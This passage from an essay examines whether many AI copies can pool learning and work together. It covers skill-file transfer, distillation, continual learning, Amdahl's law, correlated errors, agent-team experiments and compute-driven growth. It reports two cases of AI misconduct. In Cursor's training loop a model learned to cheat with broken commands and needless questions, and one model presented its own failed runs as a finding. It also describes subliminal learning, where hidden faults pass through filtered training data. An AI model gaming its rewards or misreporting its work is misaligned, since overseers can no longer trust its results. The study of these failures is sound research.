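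Skill files can also pass between different models. In *WikiSkill* (2026), Tang, Rashtchian and colleagues had models develop skill files through practice, then swapped the files between them. One small model's score on spreadsheet tasks rose from 24 to 34 per cent with its own file and to 51 per cent with a larger model's. But files from the smallest model cut the score of Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash from 51 to 18 per cent. They were full of workarounds, such as single-line commands, which helped a weak model avoid errors but kept a stronger one from writing complete programs. Copies of the same model avoid this mismatch. In *A Wrong Turn Does Not Ruin the Journey* (2026), all five models that received another model's revised files improved, so harm on this scale may be unusual.

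Pools of shorter memories have produced smaller gains. In *Memory Transfer Learning*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents memories from other kinds of programming task. General lessons, such as how to check one's work, raised the average score on six benchmarks from 52.3 to 56 per cent. Raw records of commands and results raised the average by about one percentage point, and on one benchmark they lowered the score from 31.5 to 27 per cent.

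In *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 20 users whose web agents each had their own memories. When an agent had no experience of a website, access to lessons from the other users' agents raised the share of correct steps by 2.4 to 4.1 percentage points. The gain disappeared once the agent had its own experience of nearly all the sites. The benefits can go both ways. In *EpiCon* (2026), a memory built by one agent system helped another, and adding the second system's experience further improved most of eleven benchmark scores.

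Most tests of skill files don't require agents to find the right one. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026), the files helped less when agents had to search among 34,000 of them. Li and colleagues counted about two million public skill files, and a million copies that all took notes would soon produce far more. A false note, such as one about dates, would reach the other copies as fast as a true one. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) argues that the quality of stored experience matters more than its quantity, since unchecked records can spread errors.

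### Passing on more than text

Distillation can use examples to pass on skills that are hard to write down. The developer runs a "teacher" model on thousands of problems and trains a "student" model to reproduce its answers, preferably with the reasoning behind them. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained several smaller models on about 800,000 sample answers prepared with its reasoning model R1. A student with 32 billion weights solved 72.6 per cent of the problems from a difficult American mathematics contest. The same starting model solved only 47 per cent when DeepSeek trained it by trial and error instead.

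A student needs the teacher's outputs but not its weights, so one company can distil another's model. Many developers forbid this in their terms of use. OpenAI said in 2025 that it had seen evidence of DeepSeek doing it. But the student learns only what the teacher's answers to the sample problems show. A teacher that has learned about the payment system passes this on only if the problems include making payments.

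A model can also send another its working state, the stored results of processing a text, so that the receiver needn't process the text again. Between copies of one model, this saves time but adds no information, because the receiver would have computed the same results from the text. The state is also much larger than the text. In Dean's example, the 25 gigabytes per session would take 20 seconds to cross a 10-gigabit link, whereas the text is under 100 kilobytes.

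Models can also exchange working states that contain information missing from their text. In 2025 Jiaru Zou and colleagues built teams of agents from a single model. Each agent did part of its reasoning without putting the results into words, then passed its working state to the next. On nine benchmarks, accuracy rose by up to 14.6 per cent, and the teams worked about four times as fast as teams that wrote to one another. Also in 2025, Tianyu Fu and colleagues enabled different models to exchange states by training a small network to translate one model's working state into the other's. The pairs were 3 to 5 per cent more accurate than pairs that exchanged text, and about twice as fast.

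These experiments used fairly small models, and Fu's method requires a new translator for each pair of them. A supervisor checking what one agent has passed to another can read a note but not a working state.

### Learning on the job

These routes would matter less if each copy could learn as it worked, the way a new employee does. Researchers call this continual learning. One obstacle is that a network tends to lose old skills when it learns new ones, because many skills depend on the same weights.

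Suppose a model's old skill works as long as two of its weights add up to 2, and both weights are currently 1. A new skill needs the first weight to be 3. Training on the new task alone raises the first weight to 3 and leaves the second at 1, so they add up to 4 and the old skill fails. Weights of 3 and −1 would serve both skills, but training won't lower the second weight unless the data include examples of the old task. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this problem in 1989, when their network learned to add one to other numbers and then forgot how while learning to add two. Researchers now usually call it catastrophic forgetting.

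Developers can prevent much of this forgetting by mixing old examples into the new data, though each update then takes more computation. They can also limit changes to the weights that matter most for old skills, or train a small add-on and leave the original weights unchanged, but these methods limit how much the model can learn.

Researchers disagree about how hard the rest of the problem is. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning by trial and error, calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. He has co-founded a company to build agents that learn continuously. His proposed cure draws on an algorithm that keeps resetting the least useful parts of a network. In tests published in 2024, that algorithm kept small networks able to learn new tasks, which is a different problem from remembering old ones. Google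 Research's *The sleep framework* proposes another method, designed for language models. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* quotes a prediction that researchers would solve the problem "in a satisfying way" in 2026.

Cursor's five-hour loop is an example of what a company could do by 2026. According to a summary on daily.dev, a news site for programmers, users kept the agent's edits 2.3 per cent more often and sent 3.1 per cent fewer dissatisfied replies. The model also learned to cheat by issuing broken commands to avoid negative scores and asking unnecessary questions to put off risky edits. A loop that updates every copy several times a day can spread such habits as quickly as it spreads improvements.

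The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argues in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* that if models could keep learning on the job, they could "amalgamate their learnings across all their copies". One AI would in effect be learning every job in the economy at once, and it might become superintelligent without any further improvement in its algorithms. Epoch AI similarly argues that the millions of digital workers in its estimate could acquire missing skills very quickly if they shared what they learned in use. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel passes on a suggestion from the researcher Beren Millidge that specialised agents could do jobs and then bring what they had learned back to a central model, which would distil it in batches.

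Patel doubts that any of this will happen soon. In June 2025 he gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032, and that December he wrote that it might take another 5 to 10 years. He sees no obvious way to fit continual learning into current models, and he thinks written notes are a poor substitute. He compares relying on them to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and handing the next student written instructions. He has also seen a coding agent undo an improvement because its summary of the earlier work left out why the change was made.

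Patel's saxophone comparison is partly unfair, because the next copy to read the note about dates already programs as well as the copy that wrote it and lacks only one fact. The tests of skill files show that written instructions can work well for facts and procedures of this kind. The comparison fits better when a skill consists of many small judgements that nobody has put into words, such as knowing which passages of an interview a particular editor will want to cut. Patel allows that text summaries may work better for software engineering than for other work. The blogger TheZvi, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, is less sceptical than Patel about many of these obstacles.

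Even with continual learning, merging everything the copies had learned would still be a problem. The single model that Patel imagines learning every job would have to combine weight changes from very different kinds of work, which is where averaging is hardest. Distilling in batches might avoid this, but each batch would take time. Patel also expects continual learning to arrive gradually, with rivals copying each advance, so he doubts that the first company to make progress would gain a permanent lead.

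### What records leave out

Even with a complete set of logs, a developer may be unable to teach a model to make the decisions recorded in them. In 2021 Pedro Ortega and colleagues at DeepMind explained why. Suppose a developer trains a model on records of a programmer who prepares invoices. Half her clients are American and half European, and she always uses the right date format because she has seen their contracts, which aren't in the records. A model that imitates her without seeing the contracts can only guess, so it will use each format half the time. But in the records, a day-first date always goes with a European client. Once the model has written such a date, it treats its own guess as proof that the client is European and adds European tax. The probability that the client is European is still 50 per cent, because the model's guess reveals nothing about the client.

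Ortega and colleagues called such errors delusions. To avoid them, a model has to treat its own actions as things it caused, not as clues. It can learn this from feedback on its own actions, for instance if the programmer shows what she would have done in the situation the model got into, but not from records of her own work.

Copies of an AI model can avoid the difficulty faced by the model in this example, because the operator can save all the text in a copy's context. The difficulty returns if the developer removes confidential material, such as the contracts, before training.

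Developers often have to remove such material or do without the logs. Since 2023 OpenAI has promised not to train on data that businesses send through its API unless they agree, and Anthropic has similar terms for business customers. European law restricts the use of personal data to the purposes for which a company collected it, and in many cases lets people demand its deletion. A firm can delete a note in seconds, but the only reliable way to remove one person's data from trained weights is to retrain the model. Some customers also have commercial objections. A bank would not want its AI supplier to teach rival banks how it detects fraud.

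Pooling can cause mistakes even when everyone consents. In one experiment, Hu and colleagues let agents see other users' preferences, clearly labelled and with instructions not to apply them. Some agents applied them anyway. Average results were better when agents shared only general procedures and each agent looked up preferences in its own user's memory.

These limits mostly apply between customers. One company can let a thousand copies share everything they learn about its systems, and a developer can do the same with the copies it uses for its own research. Contracts would not stop a thief who had stolen the weights from doing this too.

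### Faults that pass along with skills

Distillation can transmit traits that don't visibly appear in the training data. Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They instructed a teacher model to love owls, had it continue lists of numbers, discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers, and trained a student model on the rest. The student named the owl more than 60 per cent of the time when asked for its favourite animal, up from 12 per cent before the training. When the researchers instead used numbers from a teacher they had trained to write insecure code, the student gave harmful answers to nearly a tenth of a set of ordinary questions.

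The effect largely depended on the teacher and student sharing a base model. A trait slightly changes everything a teacher produces, including its choice of numbers. A student that starts from the same weights and learns to match those outputs tends to become more like the teacher in other ways. Cloud and colleagues proved a version of this for a single small step of training. If the starting weights differ, training on the same numbers moves the student in some other direction.

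Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect is fragile. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves computing power by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. In their tests on small downloadable models, preferences generally passed on only when the add-on was neither too small nor too large, and the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. The effect also usually depended on giving the student the same opening instructions in use as in training. One student that learned from a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50 per cent of its answers under the original instructions, but in only 13 per cent without them.

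This is less reassuring than it sounds, because a company's agents often keep the same opening instructions in training and in use, and LoRA is a popular way to adapt a model to a particular job. The results also don't settle what happens in OpenAI's models, because OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in those models. A developer that distils a model into a new version on the same base could therefore remove every objectionable sentence from the training text and still pass on a fault. Using a teacher with a different base model would be safer, though the developer would still have to check its answers for ordinary errors.

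## How much work a group of copies gets done

A thousand coding agents working on a thousand unrelated faults get about a thousand times as much done as one agent. If they all work on the same fault, they may get hardly more done than one would alone. Most large jobs fall between these cases, because agents can work separately on only some parts of them. Whether the fourth premise holds, that copies can work together, therefore depends as much on the kind of work as on the AI.

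### Why a million copies are not a million times as fast

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl described a limit on machines with several processors, and it applies to any group of workers. Suppose that a fraction s of a job has to happen in sequence, and that n workers share the rest equally. Amdahl's law gives the speed-up compared with one worker:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ n)

Suppose the firm wants to convert its payment system to a new programming language, and one agent could do it in 100 hours. A second agent would be no help for 5 of those hours, because one agent has to decide how to organise the new program before the others can start, and one has to fit the parts together at the end. The other 95 hours go on separate modules.

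| Copies | Time on the modules | Total time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 hours | 100 hours | 1 |
| 20 | 4.75 hours | 9.75 hours | 10.3 |
| 1,000 | 5.7 minutes | 5.1 hours | 19.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.3 seconds | 5 hours | 20 |

If 5 per cent of a job must happen in sequence, no number of copies can finish it more than 20 times as fast as one. If the job would take one copy 100 hours, going from a thousand copies to a million saves less than six minutes.

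The firm can finish sooner by speeding up the sequential part. In Dean's example of 1,000 inference chips, an operator could make each copy 30 times as fast by running far fewer of them. The 5 hours would then shrink to 10 minutes, and the firm could still give the modules to many slow copies. This helps only when the time is spent on computation. A faster copy waits just as long for a customer's reply or for cells to grow in a dish.

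The computer scientist John Gustafson pointed out in 1988 that people with more workers also tend to take on bigger jobs. If the payment system were 100 times as large and still needed only 5 hours of planning and assembly, the limit on the speedup would rise from 20 to 1,901. Larger programs usually need more planning, so the real limit would probably be lower. Even so, Amdahl's law limits how fast a group can finish one job much more than how many jobs it can finish.

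In another respect, the law overestimates the speedup, because it assumes that every worker gets an equal share. Parallel work takes as long as its slowest worker. With a thousand copies on the payment system, one module that turns out to need three hours would add nearly three hours to the whole job. *SquidAgent* (2026) describes a system that accounts for this by estimating how many tokens each part of a task will need and splitting a stage among several agents only if that would save time.

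The law also leaves out the work of communicating. Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of a large operating system at IBM, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later, partly because the newcomers need teaching and partly because everyone has more colleagues to consult. A group of n workers contains n(n − 1) ÷ 2 pairs, which is 45 for ten workers and 499,500 for a thousand. Copies of a coding agent need little teaching, but each message they read uses tokens and takes up part of their context. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that when agents communicate without any fixed structure, the efficiency with which they use tokens varies non-linearly with their number. It proposes a remedy also taken from Brooks, who wanted programmers to work like a surgical team, with one person doing the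 critical work and the rest assisting.

### When copies check one another

The firm can also have many copies do the same task and compare the results. Before it installs a change to the payment system, it might ask a million copies to estimate how much money the change puts at risk, and take the average. If their errors were independent, overestimates would cancel underestimates and the average would be extremely accurate. But copies of one model have the same weights, learned from the same data, so they tend to be wrong in the same direction.

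The correlation between two copies' errors, r, measures this tendency. It is 0 if one copy's error gives no information about another's, and 1 if the two always err alike. If single estimates have variance σ², the average of n of them has variance σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n. An average of m independent estimates has variance σ² ÷ m. Setting the two equal shows how many independent estimates the n correlated ones are worth:

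m = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Number of copies | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 10 | 2 |

A million judgements whose errors correlate at 0.1 are worth about ten independent ones. As n grows, m approaches 1 ÷ r, so the firm would gain almost nothing by paying for more than a hundred copies. The formula is a rough guide for yes-or-no votes, and the result can be worse than it predicts. If most of the copies wrongly believe that the payment system expects dates to start with the day, a larger vote makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

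Different models share many errors, and copies of one model probably share more. In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the answers of over 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Picking at random among three wrong options would have produced agreement a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Toloka's *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn't move* reports that when agents using models from two laboratories both failed a task that required applying a company's policies, they had at least one identical error 71 per cent of the time, against a baseline of 30 per cent. Toloka sells data and testing to AI developers, so it has an interest in finding blind spots, but its result agrees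 with the academic one. Neither figure can be used as r in the formula, because both count only the cases in which two models fail together.

Copies of one model don't all make the same mistakes, because they choose their tokens partly at random. In 2022 Xuezhi Wang and colleagues had a Google model answer school mathematics problems 40 times each and took the most common answer to each problem. Accuracy rose from 56.5 to 74.4 per cent. Bradley Brown and colleagues (2024) tried many more attempts and found that taking the most common answer stopped helping after a few hundred. Checking the attempts with automatic tests worked far better. On a set of real software faults, a model's first attempt passed the tests for 15.9 per cent of the faults, and at least one of 250 attempts passed for 56 per cent. The tests don't depend on the model's judgement, so they can identify a correct attempt even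 when the other 249 are wrong.

Correlated errors therefore make copies less useful as voters and as reviewers of one another's work, but they do not stop copies from dividing up separate tasks. Suppose a thousand copies work on a project, each writing a different module, and each has a 2 per cent chance of making a serious mistake. The expected number of sound modules is 980 whether or not the mistakes are correlated. Correlation affects how the bad modules are spread across projects. Most projects will have about 20 if errors are independent, whereas most may have none and a few may have hundreds if errors are highly correlated.

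### What a firm of copies could do that a firm of people can't

Arguments that groups of copies will get a lot done usually start from the weaknesses of human organisations. In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), Dwarkesh Patel argues that people think too much about how clever a single AI will be and too little about what a firm could do with staff it can copy. He imagines Google with a million AI engineers, each with the skill, judgement and unwritten knowledge of its best engineers.

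The value of duplicating the best worker depends on how much workers differ. If a firm has 100 programmers whose output varies with a standard deviation of 40 per cent of the average, the best of them probably gets about twice as much done as the average one, so replacing everyone with copies of her would roughly double the firm's output. An employer of AI can test different models, sets of instructions and specially trained versions on real work, then deploy only the best. It would also learn from those tests roughly what to expect of the thousandth copy, whereas a firm that hires a thousand people has to assess each of them separately. The gain comes only once, because after every worker is a copy of the best one, adding more copies doesn't raise the average quality any further.

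Patel expects copying to change management even more than it changes labour. The head of a large company today knows very little of what goes on in it, and passes decisions down through layers of managers who each know part of what is happening. Copies of a single AI executive could work in every department and report to a central model. Genewein and colleagues similarly argue that human organisations need deep hierarchies because people communicate slowly, while an AI chief executive might be able to talk to every employee.

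If a million workers each send the planner a daily report of 100 tokens, it receives 100 million tokens a day. A model that takes in 10,000 tokens a second could read them in under three hours, which no human executive could do. But with a context of a million tokens, it could consider only a hundredth of them at once. To consider the whole firm at once, it would need summaries of the reports, and whoever wrote them would be doing a middle manager's job. The hierarchy would be much flatter than a human one, perhaps with one layer where a company now has eight, but each summary would still leave things out.

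The last advantage, being able to add or stop copies at will, is the easiest to accept because operators already have it. Genewein and colleagues illustrate it with the history of computer chips. Economists estimate that keeping chips improving at their long-run rate now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Human institutions took decades to expand that much. An operator of artificial researchers could multiply their number by 20 within hours by taking compute from other uses, or within weeks by installing more. These researchers would still have to wait for their experiments.

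None of these advantages is a gain from co-operation in the narrow sense. Genewein and colleagues think human groups owe their collective intelligence mainly to parallel work, which gets round the limits of a single mind, and to the diversity that comes from specialisation. A hospital gets more from a surgeon, an anaesthetist and a radiologist than from three surgeons, because each knows things the others don't. Copies can clearly work in parallel, but whether a group of near-identical copies, perhaps with different instructions, can gain similar diversity is an open research question. The specialists in today's groups of agents are often one general model with different instructions, so much of what these groups gain comes from parallel work.

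### Ten copies, a hundred copies

*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) tested copies of a small Qwen model on 12 long tasks, including writing fast programs for AI chips, formal mathematics and breaking into a web browser. Each copy worked for 12 hours, and a program could score any solution at any time. Some copies worked alone, and others worked in teams whose members could post notes to a shared forum and read each other's. The teams had no manager or assigned roles.

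A team of ten copies that share what they learn can do better than the best of ten copies working alone. On one machine-learning task, the team scored 79.0 on average, while the best of ten separate copies scored 69.1. The team scored higher on eight of the 12 tasks. Both arrangements used ten copies for the same length of time, so the difference must come from what the copies told one another. In one run, a copy found a new best solution, and six of its eight teammates adopted it within ten minutes.

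The same habit harms larger groups. Wang and colleagues ran single teams of up to 100 copies on four of the tasks, and scores fell on all four when the team grew from 64 to 100. The copies converged on one approach early and stopped looking for others. Splitting the 100 into ten separate teams of ten and keeping the best team's result beat the single team on all four tasks, by 8 to 30 per cent. On two of the tasks, the team of 100 did worse than the best of 100 copies that never communicated.

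A little statistics explains why the middle arrangement wins. If the scores of separate attempts follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of N attempts is

μ + σ × a

where a grows very slowly with N. It is about 1.5 for ten attempts, 2.5 for a hundred and 4.9 for a million. Running 10,000 times as many separate copies, from a hundred to a million, therefore adds only about 2.4 standard deviations to the best result. Working in teams raises μ itself. On the machine-learning task, the average for a team of ten was 2.3 of the single copies' standard deviations above the average for one copy. A single huge team may also have a high μ, but it is only one attempt, so it gets no benefit from luck.

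Ten teams of ten copies beat 100 separate copies on 10 of the 12 tasks and scored 27 per cent higher on average across all 12. The advantage was greatest on tasks where a single copy seldom made progress. In formal mathematics, the best of 100 separate copies scored 19.0 out of 100, while the best team scored 54.8. When Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a stronger model, teams helped much less on the tasks that were easy for that model.

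On the machine-learning task, adding a second copy raised the average score more than doubling the time did. A single copy's average rose from 52.0 to 52.7 when it had 12 hours instead of 6, while two copies working together for 6 hours scored 5.4 points more than one copy. This supports the argument from copying, because a developer can add copies more easily than it can improve a single copy.

The evidence is weakest for large teams, which had only one to five runs at each size. In the teams of 64 and 100, the forum's index listed only the newest posts and those a copy hadn't read, so a better forum might have kept those teams improving for longer. More importantly, every task came with a program that could score the results. If the firm wants the best of ten designs for a new payment system, it has no such program, so a person has to choose, or the copies have to vote even though their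 errors are correlated.

### Managers, messages and sequential work

Another experiment by Wang and colleagues counts against central planning. They replaced the forum with a manager, a copy that assigned work to the others and collected their reports. On three tasks, these teams did worse than both the unmanaged teams and the separate copies at every budget size. Workers had to wait for the manager and could share discoveries only through it.

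*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), a Google-led study, found that the benefit of using a team of agents depends on the task. Teams had done well on simpler tests, and one system's score on short programming problems rose steadily with team size, to 89 per cent with five agents. The Google study used tasks in which agents have to act, see what happens and act again. It compared a single agent with four kinds of team across 180 combinations of model, team and task, holding computation equal. On financial analysis, which divides into separate questions about revenue, costs and the market, a team with a central manager did about 81 per cent better than one agent. On Minecraft planning tasks, where each step depends on the last, every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse than one agent.

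Amdahl's law predicts that a team won't help with sequential work, but not that it will do worse than a single agent. Teams do worse because their token budget is fixed, so every message about the plan uses tokens that a single agent would have used on the plan itself. Each summary also leaves out something that the next step may need. Errors spread too, multiplying about 17-fold relative to a single agent when team members worked without checking one another, and about fourfold when a manager reviewed their work. Teams stopped helping on tasks where one agent already succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time, which fits what Wang and colleagues saw with their stronger model.

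The two studies' findings about managers conflict less than they seem to, because the tasks differ. A manager can divide up a financial analysis because the parts are known in advance. In a search for a faster program, nobody knows beforehand which idea will work, so the copies do better when they share discoveries immediately.

A coordinator doesn't have to cost much. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) measured two systems for long research tasks and found that the coordinator accounted for 6 to 7 per cent of the cost in one and 1 to 2 per cent in the other. Firms might also save money by putting a strong model in charge of weaker ones. On one programming task with a $100 budget, a strong coordinator did slightly better with cheap workers than with strong ones, though on another task the strong workers were worth their price.

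Lin (2026), in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, reports a similar saving from Cursor. The company had an old and a new version of its agent swarm each build the database program SQLite from scratch, and the better-coordinated version reached similar quality at a fraction of the cost. Cursor's engineers had built a special system to record changes to the code, and Lin describes what goes wrong at 1,000 recorded changes a second, a problem no human team has ever had.

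### The price of speed

In June 2025, Anthropic gave an early account of how many tokens teamwork uses when it described the research feature of its Claude assistant. A lead agent plans the research and sends out several others to search in parallel, each with its own context. On Anthropic's own test, this system did 90 per cent better than a single agent using the lead agent's model. It did especially well on questions like finding the board members of every company in a stock index, where agents can look up each company separately. But the system used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while a single agent used about four times as many, so the team used nearly four times as many as one agent. Anthropic also found that the number of tokens alone explained 80 per cent of the differences in performance on a public test of web research. Part of the 90 per cent gain therefore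 comes from using more tokens, and a single agent given the same number might have closed some of the gap. Anthropic thought most programming was a poor fit for the system, because it has fewer parts that agents can do separately.

In *Swarm Scaling* (2026; summarised in Clark 2026, *Import AI 475*), Toby Ord examines how a group of agents can use more tokens to finish a task faster. A swarm of four needed about twice as many tokens in total as a single agent to reach the same performance. Each of the four therefore used about half as many tokens as the single agent, and since they ran at the same time, they could in theory finish in half the time. Ord calls this inefficiency the "stepping on toes" effect, a term economists use for researchers duplicating or obstructing one another's work. He estimates that using ten times as many agents improves performance only as much as giving one agent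 three to five times as many tokens.

If that rate held for every tenfold increase, the loss would build up quickly:

| Agents | Worth this many times one agent's tokens |
|---|---|
| 10 | 3 to 5 |
| 1,000 | 27 to 125 |
| 1,000,000 | 729 to 15,625 |

By this estimate, a million agents on one problem would do the work of 700 to 16,000 agents and waste at least 98 per cent of their tokens. The last row is a very long extrapolation, and a group would probably split into separate projects long before it grew that large. Even so, no single agent could use 16,000 times as many tokens in the same time, so a developer in a hurry might accept the waste. Ord had hoped for a larger penalty, since a smaller one makes it easier for AI to speed up its own development. By contrast, the futurist Naam (2026) doubts in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that swarms will dramatically increase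 what AI can do.

Genewein and colleagues describe a search for "multi-agent scaling laws", which would predict a group's speed and cost from its size, its organisation and the kind of task. They cite Ord's essay as part of this search, along with *Economy of Minds* (2026) by Qi and colleagues, in which agents coordinate through economic transactions. Other work in this search points to diminishing returns. Wang and colleagues report that a system of more than a thousand agents, which its builders connected in fixed networks, improved along an S-shaped curve that levelled off. *AIRA_2* (2026) fitted a formula to the performance of one, two, four and eight research agents over 72 hours, which can be used to estimate whether adding agents or adding time would be more worthwhile. The formula assumes that extra agents help less when they already have plenty of time, so a good fit is only mild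 evidence for that claim.

### Two very large programs and some ordinary office work

Experiments use tasks that researchers can score, so their results may be a poor guide to what a firm would get from its copies. The most striking evidence from real projects comes from rewrites of large programs. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a program that runs software written in JavaScript. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), he describes converting about 535,000 lines of code from the language Zig to Rust in 11 days, as the only engineer supervising Claude. That is nearly 49,000 lines a day, or about 34 a minute around the clock, faster than most people could read them.

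The code-hosting company GitHub rebuilt the program behind its Copilot agent in about three and a half months. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (November 2026), in the newsletter Engineer's Codex, reports that the new program has over 800,000 lines of Rust and that one engineer, with a team behind him, led most of the work. He put the AI bill at about $120,000, or 15 cents a line, and thought the job would once have kept a whole team busy for a year or two. If that team had eight engineers at $250,000 a year each, it would have cost $2 million to $4 million. The saving is smaller than the difference between these figures because GitHub also paid its staff during the rewrite. The estimate of a year or two is also the engineer's own untested guess.

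Both jobs suited copies unusually well. The old program was a complete specification of the new one, so most of the hard decisions, such as what the program should do and for whom, were already made. It divided into thousands of files that agents could convert separately, which kept the sequential part of the work, in Amdahl's sense, small. Agents could also check each piece by comparing its behaviour with the original's, so the original acted as a scorer like the one in the experiment with teams. A new product would have no original to check against, and more of the work on it would have to be done in sequence.

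Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and its staff judged the results by the standards they apply to one another (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. Epoch AI would hand a task over to a model only if it met 100 per cent of them, and it would have rejected or sent back every one of these pieces of work if a person had submitted it.

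The models failed mostly through poor judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22 per cent of its runs produced no answer, then presented this as an important finding about the models under test. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch AI's graphic style but still made a chart too crowded to read. The models did better at programming and data analysis, where the task was clearer. Hong and colleagues had removed the task of making basic charts because Fable 5.1 now usually gets it right first time, and Epoch AI has partly automated that step. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested the two companies' newest models and four others in November and found that none met the standard for an employee.

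A thousand copies of Fable 5.2 would not obviously do this work better than one. They could produce a thousand charts, some of which might be good, but the copies can't tell a crowded chart from a clear one, so a member of staff would have to look through them. For tasks like these, the number of people available to check the work limits output, just as the sequential 5 per cent does in Amdahl's law. Each improvement in the model moves some tasks out of this category, as it did with basic charts, and the firm can then run as many copies on them as it likes.

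AI agents are improving quickly at freelance work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports on a test in which agents attempt real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and web design, and human judges compare each result to a paid professional's. When the test first appeared, the best agent did as well as the professional on 2.5 per cent of the projects. By mid-2026, Fable 5 did so on 15.8 per cent, about twice the figure for Opus 4.8. On most of the other projects, running more copies would only have produced more work that a client couldn't use.

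## Whether the workforce could enlarge itself

A fixed number of chips can run only a limited number of copies, so the workforce could enlarge itself only if its own work brought in more chips or fit more copies onto each one.

Effective compute is already growing quickly with people doing most of the work. Genewein and colleagues reach their figure of tenfold a year by multiplying three rates. A dollar buys about 1.5 times as much compute each year, companies spend about 2.5 times as many dollars on it, and better algorithms let the same compute do about three times as much:

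1.5 × 2.5 × 3 ≈ 11

They round this down to ten and warn that the uncertainties multiply too. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, as one analysis they cite found for recent models, effective compute would grow about 22-fold a year. If algorithms improved threefold a year but spending stopped growing, it would grow 4.5-fold. After ten years, the higher rate would have produced about ten million times as much effective compute as the lower one.

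Copies could raise all three rates by earning money for more hardware, researching more efficient software, and helping design and build better chips.

### Earning the price of another chip

An owner has a reason to add a chip whenever the copies on it earn more per hour than the chip costs. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an article from the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, gives the example of a chip that costs about $2 an hour and does work worth $20 or even $200. At $20, a chip running all year costs $17,520 and brings in $175,200, enough to pay for ten chips the following year. An owner who started with 1,000 chips and reinvested all the income once a year would have a million chips after three years.

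The gap between earnings and costs would not stay that wide. Copies take the most valuable jobs first and then compete with one another for the rest, while their owners bid against one another for scarce chips. Suppose that each doubling of the workforce cuts the earnings of a chip-hour by 30 per cent and raises its cost by 15 per cent:

| Size of the workforce | Earnings per chip-hour | Cost per chip-hour |
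|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20.00 | $2.00 |
| 2 | $14.00 | $2.30 |
| 4 | $9.80 | $2.65 |
| 8 | $6.86 | $3.04 |
| 16 | $4.80 | $3.50 |
| 32 | $3.36 | $4.02 |

Growth stops at about 25 times the original size. The percentages are invented, but any steady fall in earnings eventually stops growth. The floor for Hanson's uploaded lawyers was the lowest wage any of them would accept, while here it is the cost of the chip. Growth can resume if a better model or more efficient software reopens the gap between earnings and that cost.

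If manufacturers couldn't make any more chips, buyers would bid the price of a chip-hour up towards $20 and the workforce wouldn't grow. But the manufacturers would collect most of the money and have a strong incentive to spend it on new factories.

80,000 Hours estimates that leading AI companies' compute grows three- to fourfold a year and their revenue four- to fivefold, so revenue per unit of compute has been rising slightly. This is only mild evidence that AI systems could earn enough to pay for their own expansion, because the models were also improving and many customers were buying for the first time. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower figure for revenue growth, about threefold a year, and notes that the companies pay for most of their spending with investors' money. Expected earnings have therefore financed more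 chips so far than actual earnings have. Investors could keep funding growth for years, but they could also stop suddenly.

### Research that fits more copies on each chip

If researchers halve the compute each copy needs, the same chips can run twice as many copies. This requires no new chip factory, and a company can put new software to use within days. Past efficiency gains have been large. By Cunningham and colleagues' measure, the compute needed to train a model as good as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell 700-fold by 2026.

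Suppose that copies can do all the research. Let A be the efficiency of the software and C the amount of compute, which stays fixed. The number of copies doing research is then proportional to A × C. A standard model from the economics of innovation gives the speed at which efficiency improves:

dA/dt = A^(1 − b) × (A × C)^l

The exponent l is the return to added researchers. If l is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if they duplicate one another's work, l is lower. The exponent b measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If b is 1, the same researchers improve efficiency by half as large a percentage each year once efficiency has doubled. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

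growth rate of A = C^l × A^(l − b)

Since C is fixed, the growth rate rises with A when l is greater than b, and falls when l is smaller. The table shows how long successive doublings of efficiency take if the first takes 12 months.

| l | b | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | 12 months | 14.8 | 18.2 | 22.4 |
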